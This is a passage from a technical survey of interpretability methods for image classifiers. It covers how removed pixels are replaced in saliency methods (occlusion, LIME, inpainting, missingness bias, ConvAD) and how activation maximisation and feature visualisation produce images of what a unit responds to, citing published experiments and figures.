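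Karakaya and Ercetin attribute this collapse to the information limit, but ordinary regression also fails when there are as many unknown coefficients as observations. The theorem is also hard to apply to a real classifier. A trained network normally returns the same score for the same image, so most of the "noise" is the linear model's error in fitting those scores. Karakaya and Ercetin treat that error as random and say that this gives a lower bound on the information per query, but a proof of impossibility needs an upper bound.

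In another of their experiments, they removed the random noise and let pairs of superpixels interact, so that the effect of one depended on whether the other was present, as with the two birds. A stronger signal did not eliminate the errors of either regression method. For the two-bird image, more queries would give a more precise estimate of the value 0.425, but the linear model would still miss every score by 0.20.

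## What should replace the pixels that are removed?

Removing a patch from the two-bird image left nothing in its place that could affect the score, but this isn't possible with real photographs. A convolutional network needs a number at every pixel, so a removed region has to be replaced with something, and the classifier responds to the replacement as well as to the rest of the image. The classifier doesn't determine what the replacement should be, yet learned masks and local surrogate models both depend on that choice.

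Suppose every replaced patch makes the two-bird image look a little strange and multiplies the "bird" score by 0.8, whatever the patch covered. Removing bird A alone now lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.70, and removing one background patch lowers it to 0.72. An occlusion map therefore gives each bird 0.20 and each background patch 0.18, although the background contains no evidence of a bird. Equal-weight LIME separates them better, giving each bird 0.35 and each background patch 0.11, but the background should get 0. With a penalty of 0.1 per patch, the preservation game previously kept a single bird, but now it keeps the whole image.

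### What each replacement removes and adds

Dabkowski and Gal point out that every way of removing evidence also introduces new evidence. For example, filling a region with constant green may make the classifier respond as if it were grass, which can raise the scores of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe". Black and grey have less obvious associations, but they are also arbitrary choices.

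A flat colour can also fail to remove what it covers. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight rules for choosing LIME's replacement colour on a photograph of a band-aid, including black, the average colour of the image and the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels. LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important superpixel under any of these rules. They explain that LIME works poorly when the replacement colour is close to the original, or when the outline of the superpixel reveals its content.

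Blur leaves colours and large shapes in place, so it removes little from a photograph of a seashore or mountains. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) blurred the whole of 2,000 ImageNet photographs at the strength that Fong and Vedaldi used. The classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess.

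Agarwal and Nguyen also compared flat grey, noise and blur with inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with content that fits the surroundings. They cut the bird out of each of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in these four ways, and counted how often a classifier still gave the correct label. The classifier had labelled 92.3% of the original photographs correctly.

| Replacement | What remains of the bird | What the replacement adds | Still labelled correctly |
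|---|---|---|---|
| blur | colours, rough shape | a soft patch | 26.4% |
| flat grey | outline | a flat patch with sharp edges | 13.3% |
| inpainting | whatever the generator restores | plausible texture or objects | 8.9% |
| noise | outline | fine, unnatural texture | 4.4% |

Noise left the fewest recognisable birds, but it isn't necessarily the best way to remove a bird, because the noise itself may have made the classifier fail on those images. Some of the 8.9% for inpainting may come from the habitat around the bird. The habitat is real evidence, and a good replacement should leave it unchanged.

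### Missing evidence or a strange image?

More generally, the out-of-distribution objection is that an altered image may be unlike anything the classifier was trained on. If its class score falls, the alteration may have removed evidence or made the image strange, and we can't tell which from the score alone. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs, a grey square over part of a freight car lowered the class probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out parts of the background while the car was still present lowered it to 0.003. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that the background mattered more than the car.

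Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, credit the most concrete version of this objection to Sara Hooker and colleagues but find it too weak. They argue that the cause of the fall is clear for a single trained model, since replacing the features changed the prediction. The altered input would be ordinary only for a model trained on different data, which would be a different model.

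Their own objection is that the explanation misleads people, who expect it to reflect what the model has learned from data. On inputs unlike its training data, a model's output depends heavily on other things, such as its random starting weights. They imagine training BERT, a language model, to label single words as positive or negative, then explaining each label by swapping the word for a special mask token. Every explanation would depend on the model's score for that token, which never appeared in the training data.

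Hase and colleagues are right about the cause, but the edit still has two effects, and a saliency map attributes both to the region that was edited. In the two-bird example, the 0.18 for a background patch correctly describes the effect of the edit but is wrong as a measure of the evidence in the background.

Their remedy is to train the model on altered inputs so that such inputs are no longer unusual for it. For each example in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps between 5% and 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six text datasets. They did not test image classifiers, and the remedy only helps someone who can retrain the model.

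### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on images and named it missingness bias. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. With a random half of each image missing, a ResNet-50 gave far too many of them labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". These labels fit the pattern of black squares better than the visible parts of the photographs.

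The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. Other colours and random noise had much the same effect. Blur produced less bias, but people could still roughly tell what was in a fully blurred photograph. Agarwal and Nguyen found the same pattern in 100,000 greyed-out copies that LIME made from 200 photographs. Three classes accounted for about 20.5% of the top labels: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom.

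Jain and colleagues then ran LIME on the ResNet-50 with eight replacement colours. The top patches for any two colours overlapped little more than random lists would. They also blacked out LIME's top patches, and the prediction changed about as quickly as it did with random patches. Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks did no better. This second test has the same bias, because it also blacks out patches, so it doesn't prove that the maps were worthless. The disagreement between colours is stronger evidence against the maps, since it doesn't depend on that test.

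Vision transformers can work without replacement pixels. They turn each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The attention layers accept any number of tokens, so one can delete the tokens for the removed patches. A convolutional network can't do this because its filters slide across an unbroken grid.

A small vision transformer often kept its original label even when the tokens for large parts of the image were deleted. When the label did change, the new one was usually related, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm. Deleting LIME's top patches now changed the prediction faster than deleting random ones.

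Missing tokens seem to disturb a transformer much less than black squares disturb a ResNet. When Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the patches missing, the ResNet became much more stable, while the transformer behaved almost as before. Part of the transformer's advantage comes from its architecture, since it was also less biased than the ResNet when they blacked out its pixels. The main limitation of dropping tokens is that a token is either present or absent, which rules out a gradient search over mask values between 0 and 1.

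### Averaging over plausible fillings

One approach for convolutional networks is to make the altered image look like a real photograph. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) ask which region would change the classifier's output most if plausible alternatives replaced it. Their method, FIDO, averages the class probability over plausible contents of the removed region, as Zintgraf and colleagues do in prediction difference analysis. However, FIDO removes many separate regions together instead of one small patch at a time, and it uses a much stronger generator.

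FIDO gives each pixel $u$ a probability $\theta_u$ of being kept. At every step it draws a batch of masks from these probabilities, fills the removed pixels with the generator, and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average of a preservation loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \theta}\left[\, \lambda \|m\|_1 - \log \frac{p_c(\Phi(x; m))}{1 - p_c(\Phi(x; m))} \,\right]$$

The final values of $\theta$ are the saliency map, which takes about a minute to compute. Each value in a sampled mask is exactly 0 or 1 because the generator needs every pixel marked as either visible or missing, and a half-faded pixel is neither. When Chang and colleagues added the same generator to Fong and Vedaldi's search, they had to threshold the continuous mask, and the results varied greatly with the threshold.

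They compared six replacements on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The table gives the error in locating the labelled object and Dabkowski and Gal's cropping score, which is low when a small crop around the marked region still gets a high class probability.

| Replacement used by FIDO | Cropping score (lower is better) | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
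| blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| random noise | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| average of nearby visible pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| generative adversarial network | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The two bottom rows are image-completion networks. The adversarial network had by far the best cropping score, even beating boxes drawn by people, at 0.392. This is good evidence for the network because the score is computed by cropping the photograph instead of filling it, so it doesn't directly favour any replacement.

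However, the same network had the worst localisation error, 10 points worse than drawing a box in the centre of every photograph. Chang and colleagues reply that their maps mark a few informative pixels, including useful context, rather than whole objects. In a photograph of a tench, for example, the map marked the net around the fish. This defence is reasonable because the classifier may well use the net.

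### Inpainting in other methods

Agarwal and Nguyen tested whether inpainting also helps other methods. They took a sliding grey square, LIME, and a revised version of Fong and Vedaldi's mask search, and changed only what replaced the removed pixels. The revised search starts from the intact photograph and adds two cells to the removed region at each step until the class probability falls to chance. They inpainted with the same adversarial network as Chang and colleagues and tested the methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

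| Method | Localisation error, original | With inpainting | Deletion score, original | With inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sliding square | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| revised mask search | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

As with the scanned pages, a lower deletion score is better. Inpainting helped on every row, even though the deletion test replaces pixels with a flat colour and so could have favoured maps made the same way. But most of the mask search's gain in localisation came from the revision. Fong and Vedaldi's original search had an error of 29.35%. The revision reduced it by about five percentage points, and inpainting reduced it by less than half a point more.

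The sliding square shows why inpainting can help. On 1,000 photographs, a grey square outside the object's box changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, while an inpainted square changed it by 0.04. The grey square therefore produced a halo of false importance around the object.

Chang and colleagues chose the preservation game because the deletion game gave them more artefacts. But preservation requires the generator to fill in a whole background from the object alone, which it was not trained to do. In Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, it put feathers and beaks in the background. They therefore use deletion, where the generator replaces an object using the background around it.

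### When the generator restores the object

A realistic fill can fail to remove the object. LILI, the version of LIME that Lindl and colleagues propose, fills in removed superpixels with LaMa, a newer inpainting network. In one photograph, they removed superpixels that covered three rose hips, but the segmentation had left thin traces of the fruit outside the mask, and LaMa redrew the rose hips from those traces.

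LILI therefore enlarges each removed superpixel by a few pixels to hide the traces. On 100 photographs, the average cropping score was −1.63 for plain LIME, −1.77 for LILI without enlargement, −1.82 with enlargement by 3 pixels and −1.69 with enlargement by 8. These differences are small compared with the variation between photographs. Enlarging a superpixel also removes part of its neighbours, which makes their coefficients harder to interpret.

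Lindl and colleagues also measured how far the altered images were from real ones, using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a network computes from two sets of images. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for LIME's flat colours and 56.5 for the older inpainting network that Agarwal and Nguyen used, so inpainted images can be further from real photographs than images with flat patches.

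Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their results depends on the generator, and expect the results to improve with better generators. But even a perfect generator would fill the gap with whatever the surroundings make likely. With bird A removed from the two-bird image and bird B still visible, it might well paint another bird. This would be a plausible fill but a poor way to test what happens when bird A is absent.

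Sometimes the person seeking an explanation can specify what should replace the removed pixels. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs from Glacier Bay, Alaska. When they used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to replace the seals with ice or water, the detector found nothing in 36 of 44 images. When they pasted the original seals onto 15 other backgrounds, detection failed in only 42 of 660 images overall, but in 31.8% of those with beach backgrounds.

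They conclude that the detector relies on the fine details of a seal's form. The new backgrounds show that it rarely needs the usual surroundings, but removing the whole animal can't show which of its features mattered, because any working detector should stop finding seals once they are gone. When the seals were to be replaced with boats, the generator produced a plausible boat in only 20 of the 44 edits. The detector labelled half of those boats as seals, a useful finding that a grey patch could not have produced.

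### Switching features off inside the network

*Activation-Deactivation*, by Chanchal and colleagues, leaves the image alone and switches off the parts of a convolutional network that correspond to the removed region. Their implementation, ConvAD, carries the mask through the network and updates it after each convolution:

$$M'(a,b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{1}{|N|}\displaystyle\sum_{(k,l) \in N} M(k,l) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

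Here $N$ is the window of locations that feeds location $(a,b)$. ConvAD sets the network's values to zero wherever $M'$ is 0. If three of the nine locations in a 3 by 3 window are visible, the average is 0.33, so the location stays on at $\tau = 0$ but is switched off at $\tau = 0.4$. Chanchal and colleagues used $\tau = 0$, which lets some removed content leak in at the edge of the mask. A higher threshold would reduce the leak but also switch off some visible content.

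They computed minimal sufficient pixel sets with ConvAD and with several replacement values, then pasted each set onto 100 plain backgrounds. The ConvAD sets kept their label more often in most cases. The other sets overlapped much more with one another than with the ConvAD sets, so switching features off changed the explanation more than changing the colour did. However, ConvAD requires access to the network's internals and so far works only for convolutional networks. Later layers also still respond to zero as a value, so ConvAD arguably moves the choice of replacement inside the network rather than removing it.

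The effect of switching features off also depends on the layer. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare a classifier's activations for an image with those for a matched copy that lacks one visual cue, such as the water behind a bird. They replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, in one layer at a time. This undoes most of the cue's effect on the class score in early layers but little of it in later ones, because by then the cue's influence has spread to other locations. ConvAD should largely avoid this problem because it starts at the first layers, but DD-CAM may not, because it masks patches at the input to a transformer's last block.

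### Is any replacement best?

No replacement has proved best across tasks. Chanchal and colleagues found no constant value that worked best for every classifier and dataset. For the RegNetY classifier, the lowest and highest pixel values gave similar results on two versions of ImageNet, but zero seemed best on the PASCAL VOC photographs. ConvAD was best or close to best throughout, but that comparison covered only three convolutional networks and 150 photographs from each dataset.

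Inpainting doesn't reliably make LIME more stable either. Agarwal and Nguyen repeated LIME with five random batches of 500 copies and got more consistent maps with inpainting than with grey, although grey did better on many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects. Lindl and colleagues ran LIME 10 times per photograph and found that plain LIME was more consistent. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.889 for plain LIME, 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for the older inpainting network. The two experiments used different classifiers and flat colours, among other differences, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting adds variation because what fills a superpixel depends on which other superpixels are missing. Inpainting is also slower. LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 4 for plain LIME.

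For a convolutional network, it makes sense to compute a separate map for each of several replacements. If a region stands out with only one of them, its apparent importance may come from the replacement.

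## How does activation maximisation picture what a unit responds to?

Activation maximisation starts from a blank or random image and changes its pixels until one unit in the network responds as strongly as possible. The resulting image, called a feature visualisation, is meant to show what the unit detects. Learned masks and local surrogate models instead start from a photograph and must replace the parts they remove. Activation maximisation needs no replacement because it removes nothing, but the search can end at an image unlike any photograph, which is another form of the out-of-distribution problem.

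### The objective and the choice of unit

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. For a unit with activation $h(x)$ on image $x$, they looked for

$$x^* = \underset{\|x\| = \rho}{\arg\max}\; h(x)$$

where $\|x\|$ is the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and $\rho$ is a fixed number. Without this limit, the search could often raise the activation indefinitely just by increasing the contrast.

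The search is the reverse of training in one respect. Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights, while activation maximisation freezes the weights and changes the image. Each step moves the image a little way along the gradient of the activation:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}$$

The step size is $\eta$. After every step, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images, and they stopped when the activation was barely rising.

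Their networks had learned from unlabelled handwritten digits and small patches of photographs, so no unit had a name. In a classifier trained on labels, the last layer has one unit for each class. Simonyan and colleagues used this to make class images for an ImageNet classifier, by maximising the class score minus a penalty on the squared norm:

$$\underset{I}{\arg\max}\; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

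They started from an image of zeros, which represents the average training photograph because they had subtracted that average from every training image. They added the average back at the end.

The same procedure works for a unit in any layer. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) writes the target as $a_i^l(\theta, x)$, the activation of unit $i$ in layer $l$ given the weights $\theta$. In a convolutional layer, the target can be a filter's response at one location or its average over the whole image. Maximising the average tends to favour an image that repeats the pattern the filter responds to most strongly everywhere.

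Simonyan and colleagues visualised a class by maximising its logit rather than its probability, because a search can raise the probability by lowering the other classes' logits. In a classifier with two classes, for example, an image with logits of 10 and 9 gives the first class a probability of 0.73, while one with logits of 2 and −4 gives it 0.998, despite having much less evidence for that class. They also tried maximising the probability and found the results less visually prominent.

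### The link with the gradient map

For a linear classifier, the class image and the gradient map are the same picture. If the score is $w^{\top}x + b$, the objective is $w^{\top}x + b - \lambda\|x\|^2$, and its derivative is zero where

$$w - 2\lambda x = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x^* = \frac{w}{2\lambda}$$

The gradient of a linear score is always $w$, so the class image is the gradient divided by a constant. It keeps the signs, which Simonyan and colleagues' saliency map drops. For the two-pixel score $3x_1 + x_2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the gradient and the class image are both $(3, 1)$. If the image's norm is fixed at $\rho$ instead of penalised, the class image is $\rho w / \|w\|$, the same picture at a different contrast. Erhan and colleagues point out that this holds for every unit in a network's first layer, because the unit's input is a linear function of the pixels, so its feature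 visualisation is its filter.

In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image. If the search has settled at $x^*$, the derivative of the penalised objective must still be zero there, which gives

$$x^* = \frac{1}{2\lambda} \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x^*}$$

So the class image is still proportional to a gradient, but the gradient is taken at the class image itself, not at a photograph. Consider a unit that outputs the larger of two pixels, again with $\lambda = 0.5$. For a photograph $(1, 0.2)$, the gradient map is $(1, 0)$. A search that starts with the first pixel brighter also ends at $(1, 0)$, but one that starts with the second pixel slightly brighter ends at $(0, 1)$, which shows the pixel that had no influence on the photograph's score. Both images correctly show something that excites the unit, but each search finds only one of them.

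### Why unrestricted ascent finds unrecognisable images

Gradient ascent won't necessarily produce a recognisable object if there is an easier way to raise the score. Suppose the logit's derivatives with respect to the 150,528 numbers in a typical input average 0.01 in absolute value and stay roughly constant. Changing every number by 0.01 in the favourable direction then raises the logit by about 15. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, nobody would notice the change. The changes don't have to form a shape, because each number contributes separately.

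In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) measured how high such scores can go. They repeated Simonyan and colleagues' search, maximising the softmax probability and starting from the average ImageNet photograph with a little noise. The search produced mostly unrecognisable images with a probability of 99.99% for their target classes. Adding penalties made the images more recognisable but slightly lowered the probabilities.

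They also produced such images without gradients. An evolutionary algorithm altered images at random and kept the highest-scoring one for each class. When it mutated pixels separately, the median probability across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations. For 45 classes, however, it found images that scored 99% or more and looked like static. A second version built images from smooth mathematical functions, which produce regular patterns. It reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about as high as real photographs score.

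Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier estimates only $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of a class given an image. Training therefore only requires it to separate the classes from one another, and the regions it assigns to each class can extend far beyond the photographs in that class. A model that also estimated $p(x)$, how likely the image itself is, could identify an image as unusual. They call this their leading hypothesis, but the experiments don't test it directly.

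The images still share some features with the classes they are assigned to. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, "baseball" had red stitching on white, and "remote control" had a grid of buttons. A high score requires features that distinguish the class from the other 999, and these may be a small part of the object's appearance. Many of the images also repeated the same element. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the probability often fell a little, so the extra copies had been contributing to it. They conclude that such networks rely on small and medium-sized features more than on the overall structure of an object.

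Different networks share some of these features. Nguyen and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture from different random weights, and on average both gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images evolved on either one. For GoogLeNet and AlexNet, which have different architectures, the share was about 20%. The rest of the images depended on details of the network that produced them.

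Retraining the ImageNet classifier with the strange images as a separate class cut the median probability it gave to newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Fifteen rounds of the same retraining made no difference for a digit classifier, which still gave unrecognisable evolved images a probability of 99.99%.

### Penalties, blurring and random shifts

The usual remedy is to restrict the search to images that look more natural. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that any penalty works as a hidden assumption about images. Maximising an activation $s(x)$ minus a penalty $\lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the peak of

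$$\pi(x) \propto \exp\!\big(s(x)\big)\, \exp\!\big(\!-\lambda R(x)\big)$$

The second factor acts as a prior, a probability distribution over images that doesn't depend on the unit. For the squared norm, this prior treats pixels as independent, each with a variance of $1/(2\lambda)$, so an image drawn from it looks like television static. The norm penalty therefore limits contrast but doesn't favour shapes, which may be why it wasn't enough.

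A total variation penalty, also used for learned masks, relies on the better assumption that neighbouring pixels are similar, which is usually true in photographs. Blurring the image after each step has much the same effect. Fel, Boissin and colleagues object in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that both methods also suppress real fine detail, including edges. A bilateral filter, which averages only neighbouring pixels of similar colour, smooths the noise while preserving edges.

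Another approach smooths the gradient rather than the image. This stops random fluctuations between steps from building up into fine detail, but fine detail can still appear if the gradient consistently pushes towards it. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new restrictions and found that combining them gave clearer and more interpretable images than earlier versions had.

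Random shifts discourage patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, as jitter does in Fong and Vedaldi's mask search. At every step, the method applies a small random transformation $\tau$ that moves, rotates or rescales the image before the network receives it, so the search maximises the average activation $\mathbb{E}_\tau[h(\tau(x))]$.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined random transformations with a change of coordinates in their 2017 article *Feature Visualization*. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, which are patterns of light and dark stripes with different spacings and directions. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its stripes fall. As Fel and colleagues describe the method, it adjusts a list of complex numbers $z$, one for each wave, and computes the image as

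$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z \odot w)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform and $w$ multiplies coarse waves by more than fine ones. The search can still reach any image, but it takes different steps. With plain gradient ascent, a wave's change at each step is proportional to the square of its multiplier, because $w$ enters once in the derivative and once in the conversion back to an image. If $w$ is 10 for a coarse wave and 1 for a fine one, the same derivative moves the coarse wave 100 times as far. Large shapes form first, and the search may stop before the noise catches up.

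This worked for VGG, a convolutional network from 2014, with at least a dozen kinds of transformation. Fel and colleagues report that it fails on newer and deeper networks however many transformations they add. They made ten images for each of the 1,000 logits of a vision transformer and compared their average spectrum with that of ImageNet photographs. The synthetic images had far more energy in the fine waves, so boosting the coarse waves had only delayed the noise. They did not see this extra energy in VGG.

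### Fixed magnitudes and free phases

MACO, short for Magnitude Constrained Optimization, is Fel and colleagues' solution. It sets the magnitude of every wave to its average over a collection of real photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \underset{\varphi}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[ s\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \right], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\, |\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

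Here $\varphi$ is the list of phases, $r$ the list of fixed magnitudes and $\mathcal{D}$ the collection of photographs. The search can't accumulate fine noise because the total strength of the fine waves never changes. It can still shift these waves so that their stripes line up into edges. Fel and colleagues let the phases vary because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from phase.

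The constraint needs no penalty weight and halves the number of values to adjust. MACO runs for 256 steps with only two random transformations, a crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average and a little uniform noise. It also averages the gradients with respect to the pixels over all steps to make a transparency mask, which fades out areas where the gradients were small.

To test the images, Fel and colleagues made one for each of 500 classes from each of three networks and gave them to six other classifiers. Those classifiers assigned the intended class to between 48% and 97% of the MACO images, depending on the pair of networks, compared with between 20% and 64% for the 2017 Fourier method. MACO's images therefore contain evidence that is not specific to one network. But an accurate picture of something that only one network responds to would do badly on this test.

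Their experiment on FlexiViT, another vision transformer, shows the drawbacks of the restrictions. They removed parts of MACO one after another and recorded the logit and the Fréchet inception distance from real photographs.

| Method | Logit | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 211.0 |
| MACO without the transparency mask | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| and without random crops | 8.18 | 299.2 |
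| and without added noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| Fourier method | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 |

The images that activate the class unit most strongly are among the furthest from real photographs. But stronger activation doesn't always mean a less realistic image. When each method uses its random transformations, MACO's images activate the unit more strongly than the Fourier method's and are also closer to real photographs.

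Using average magnitudes still assumes something about what the unit prefers. Suppose a unit detects a fine, regular mesh. MACO cannot produce an image of the mesh alone, because that image would have almost all its energy in a few fine waves, while every MACO image contains the average amount of every wave. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to be informative, particularly if it shows a misleading feature that the classifier has learned.

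### Priors learned from images

Using a generator restricts the search much more. A generator is a network trained to turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The search adjusts the code $c$ instead of the pixels to maximise $h(G(c))$, where $G$ is the generator, so it can only produce images that the generator can make. In one recent example, the code has 4,096 numbers, far fewer than the pixel values in an ordinary photograph.

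Pictures made with a generator are realistic, but nobody can tell how much of their content is due to the unit. If a unit responds to two dark spots above a dark bar, a generator trained on portraits will probably supply a complete face with hair and ears. The activation would be high, and the picture would look like strong evidence that the unit detects faces. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the classifier's contribution to such an image from the generator's. They left generator-based methods out of their comparison because a learned prior would score best on any measure of realism.

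Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, avoided a generator for this reason. They studied TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain activity from the features of a video-trained vision transformer, rather than a classifier. They maximised the predicted activity of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, and all five runs produced eyes, noses or jaw lines. These features could not have come from a generator, because none was used. The method still restricted the images, though more mildly, through a coarse 64 by 64 Fourier grid and a small penalty on the strength of the waves. Bladon and Bent also replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face the procedure had produced, so the figure makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it was.

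The predicted activity for the optimised image was about 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent take this as a sign that the search finds a stimulus beyond anything natural rather than a typical face. The colour version also had a faint, fine texture over the face that the greyscale version lacked, though the two produced nearly the same activity.

VITAL, which Gorgun and colleagues proposed in 2025, constrains the synthetic image by pushing the statistics of its activations inside the network towards those that real images produce. It doesn't use a second network, which could introduce objects of its own, but the result still depends on which real images supply the statistics. Zhou and colleagues classify both VITAL and MACO as optimisation with regularisation.

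Their own method, EnergyDPS, replaces the search for one best image with sampling. They look for the distribution $q$ that stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images $p$ while reaching a chosen average activation. The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, \exp\!\big(\beta\, s(x)\big)$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives the activation more weight. An invented example with three kinds of image shows the difference from ordinary activation maximisation. The third column gives the share of each kind in $q$ at $\beta = 1$.

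| Kind of image | Natural probability | Activation | Share in $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary scene | 0.9 | 0 | 5.7% |
| golf ball | 0.1 | 5 | 94.3% |
| structured noise | $10^{-12}$ | 20 | 0.003% |

Unrestricted activation maximisation would return the noise, while $q$ consists almost entirely of golf balls. But at $\beta = 3$, nearly all of $q$ is noise, so the method still depends on the user's choice of $\beta$.

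EnergyDPS takes $p$ from a diffusion model, a network that creates an image by starting with noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the method estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the unit's activation on that estimate, and moves the unfinished image slightly in that direction. It uses no text prompt, unlike some earlier diffusion methods, which could only search within what a prompt can express. EnergyDPS is slower and needs more memory than ordinary activation maximisation.

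Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS and MACO on 100 internal features of DINOv3, a large vision model, and adjusted both methods to reach similar activations. EnergyDPS scored 0.579 on a measure of image quality and MACO scored 0.423. EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model, which is trained to produce good-looking images, so these scores are weak evidence about whether the pictures are accurate. They accept that a natural-image prior may favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural ones that matter to the model.

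A stronger prior makes the image clearer, but it also becomes harder to tell which features came from the classifier. Generating the image with two different priors is a partial check, since a feature that appears with only one of them may come from that prior. High activation on the finished image is a weaker check, because the image can contain a small pattern that activates the unit and a large object that doesn't.

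### Units with more than one preferred image

One picture describes a unit well only if the unit responds strongly to just one kind of input. Erhan and colleagues ran their search from nine random images for each unit. On handwritten digits and patches of 12 by 12 pixels, most runs for a unit ended at nearly the same pattern, which surprised them because a deep network's activation can have many separate peaks. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the runs no longer ended at similar patterns. They suspected that the method had worked on the earlier images only because those were so simple.

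ImageNet photographs are far more varied. A unit in the middle of the network may respond to things that have no common name, and a unit for "grocery store" might respond both to a shopfront and to shelves of fruit. The search may then produce a confusing mixture of the two or a clear picture of only one. According to Zhu and Cangelosi (2025, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune addressed this in 2016 with Multifaceted Feature Visualization, which makes a separate image for each type of input that activates a unit. They found that units in higher layers often respond to several types of input, such as different views of an object.

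Restarting from different random images is the simplest way to look for other peaks, but nothing prevents every run from ending at the same one. A diversity objective rewards images for being different. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, take the image that excites a unit most, $x_{\text{ref}}$, and search for others with two goals:

$$\max_x\; \big\| a^k(x) - a^k(x_{\text{ref}}) \big\| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_x\; \big| h(x) - h(x_{\text{ref}}) \big|$$

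Here $a^k(x)$ is the list of activations in an earlier layer $k$, or the pixels themselves. The first goal is to make the new image as different as possible from the starting image in that layer, and the second is to keep the unit's response the same. For the unit that outputs the larger of two pixels, a search that starts from $(1, 0)$ could find $(0, 1)$, which is far away but produces the same activation. The method optimises for both goals with an evolutionary algorithm that adjusts the input code of an image generator, so it doesn't need gradients.

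They applied it mainly to the class units of a ResNet-50. When they asked for a difference in the pixels, the new images varied mostly in brightness and contrast. Asking for a difference in a middle layer changed the texture, and asking for one in a late layer changed the pose.

In one test on 77 class units, the new images lowered the activation by 34% on average. That is a substantial drop for images meant to leave the activation unchanged, though Tausani and colleagues describe it as minor. The variety of images is also limited to what the generator can produce. Two very different images don't prove that a unit detects two things, since the unit may respond to something they have in common.

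### Photographs that excite a unit most

A simpler way to characterise a unit is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and keep those that activate the unit most. These are real photographs, so no prior shapes their content. Erhan and colleagues considered this approach but turned to optimisation, partly because it was unclear how many photographs to keep or how to combine them. They also noted that only part of each photograph may activate the unit, and inspection may not show which part.

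For example, the top ten photographs for some unit might all show gulls against the sky. The unit could detect gulls, wings, white shapes or just a blue background. Activation maximisation can help to distinguish these, because the image it produces doesn't need to include a gull if blue alone activates the unit strongly. This depends on how well the search works, though, and a generator that usually puts birds in skies would make the result ambiguous again.

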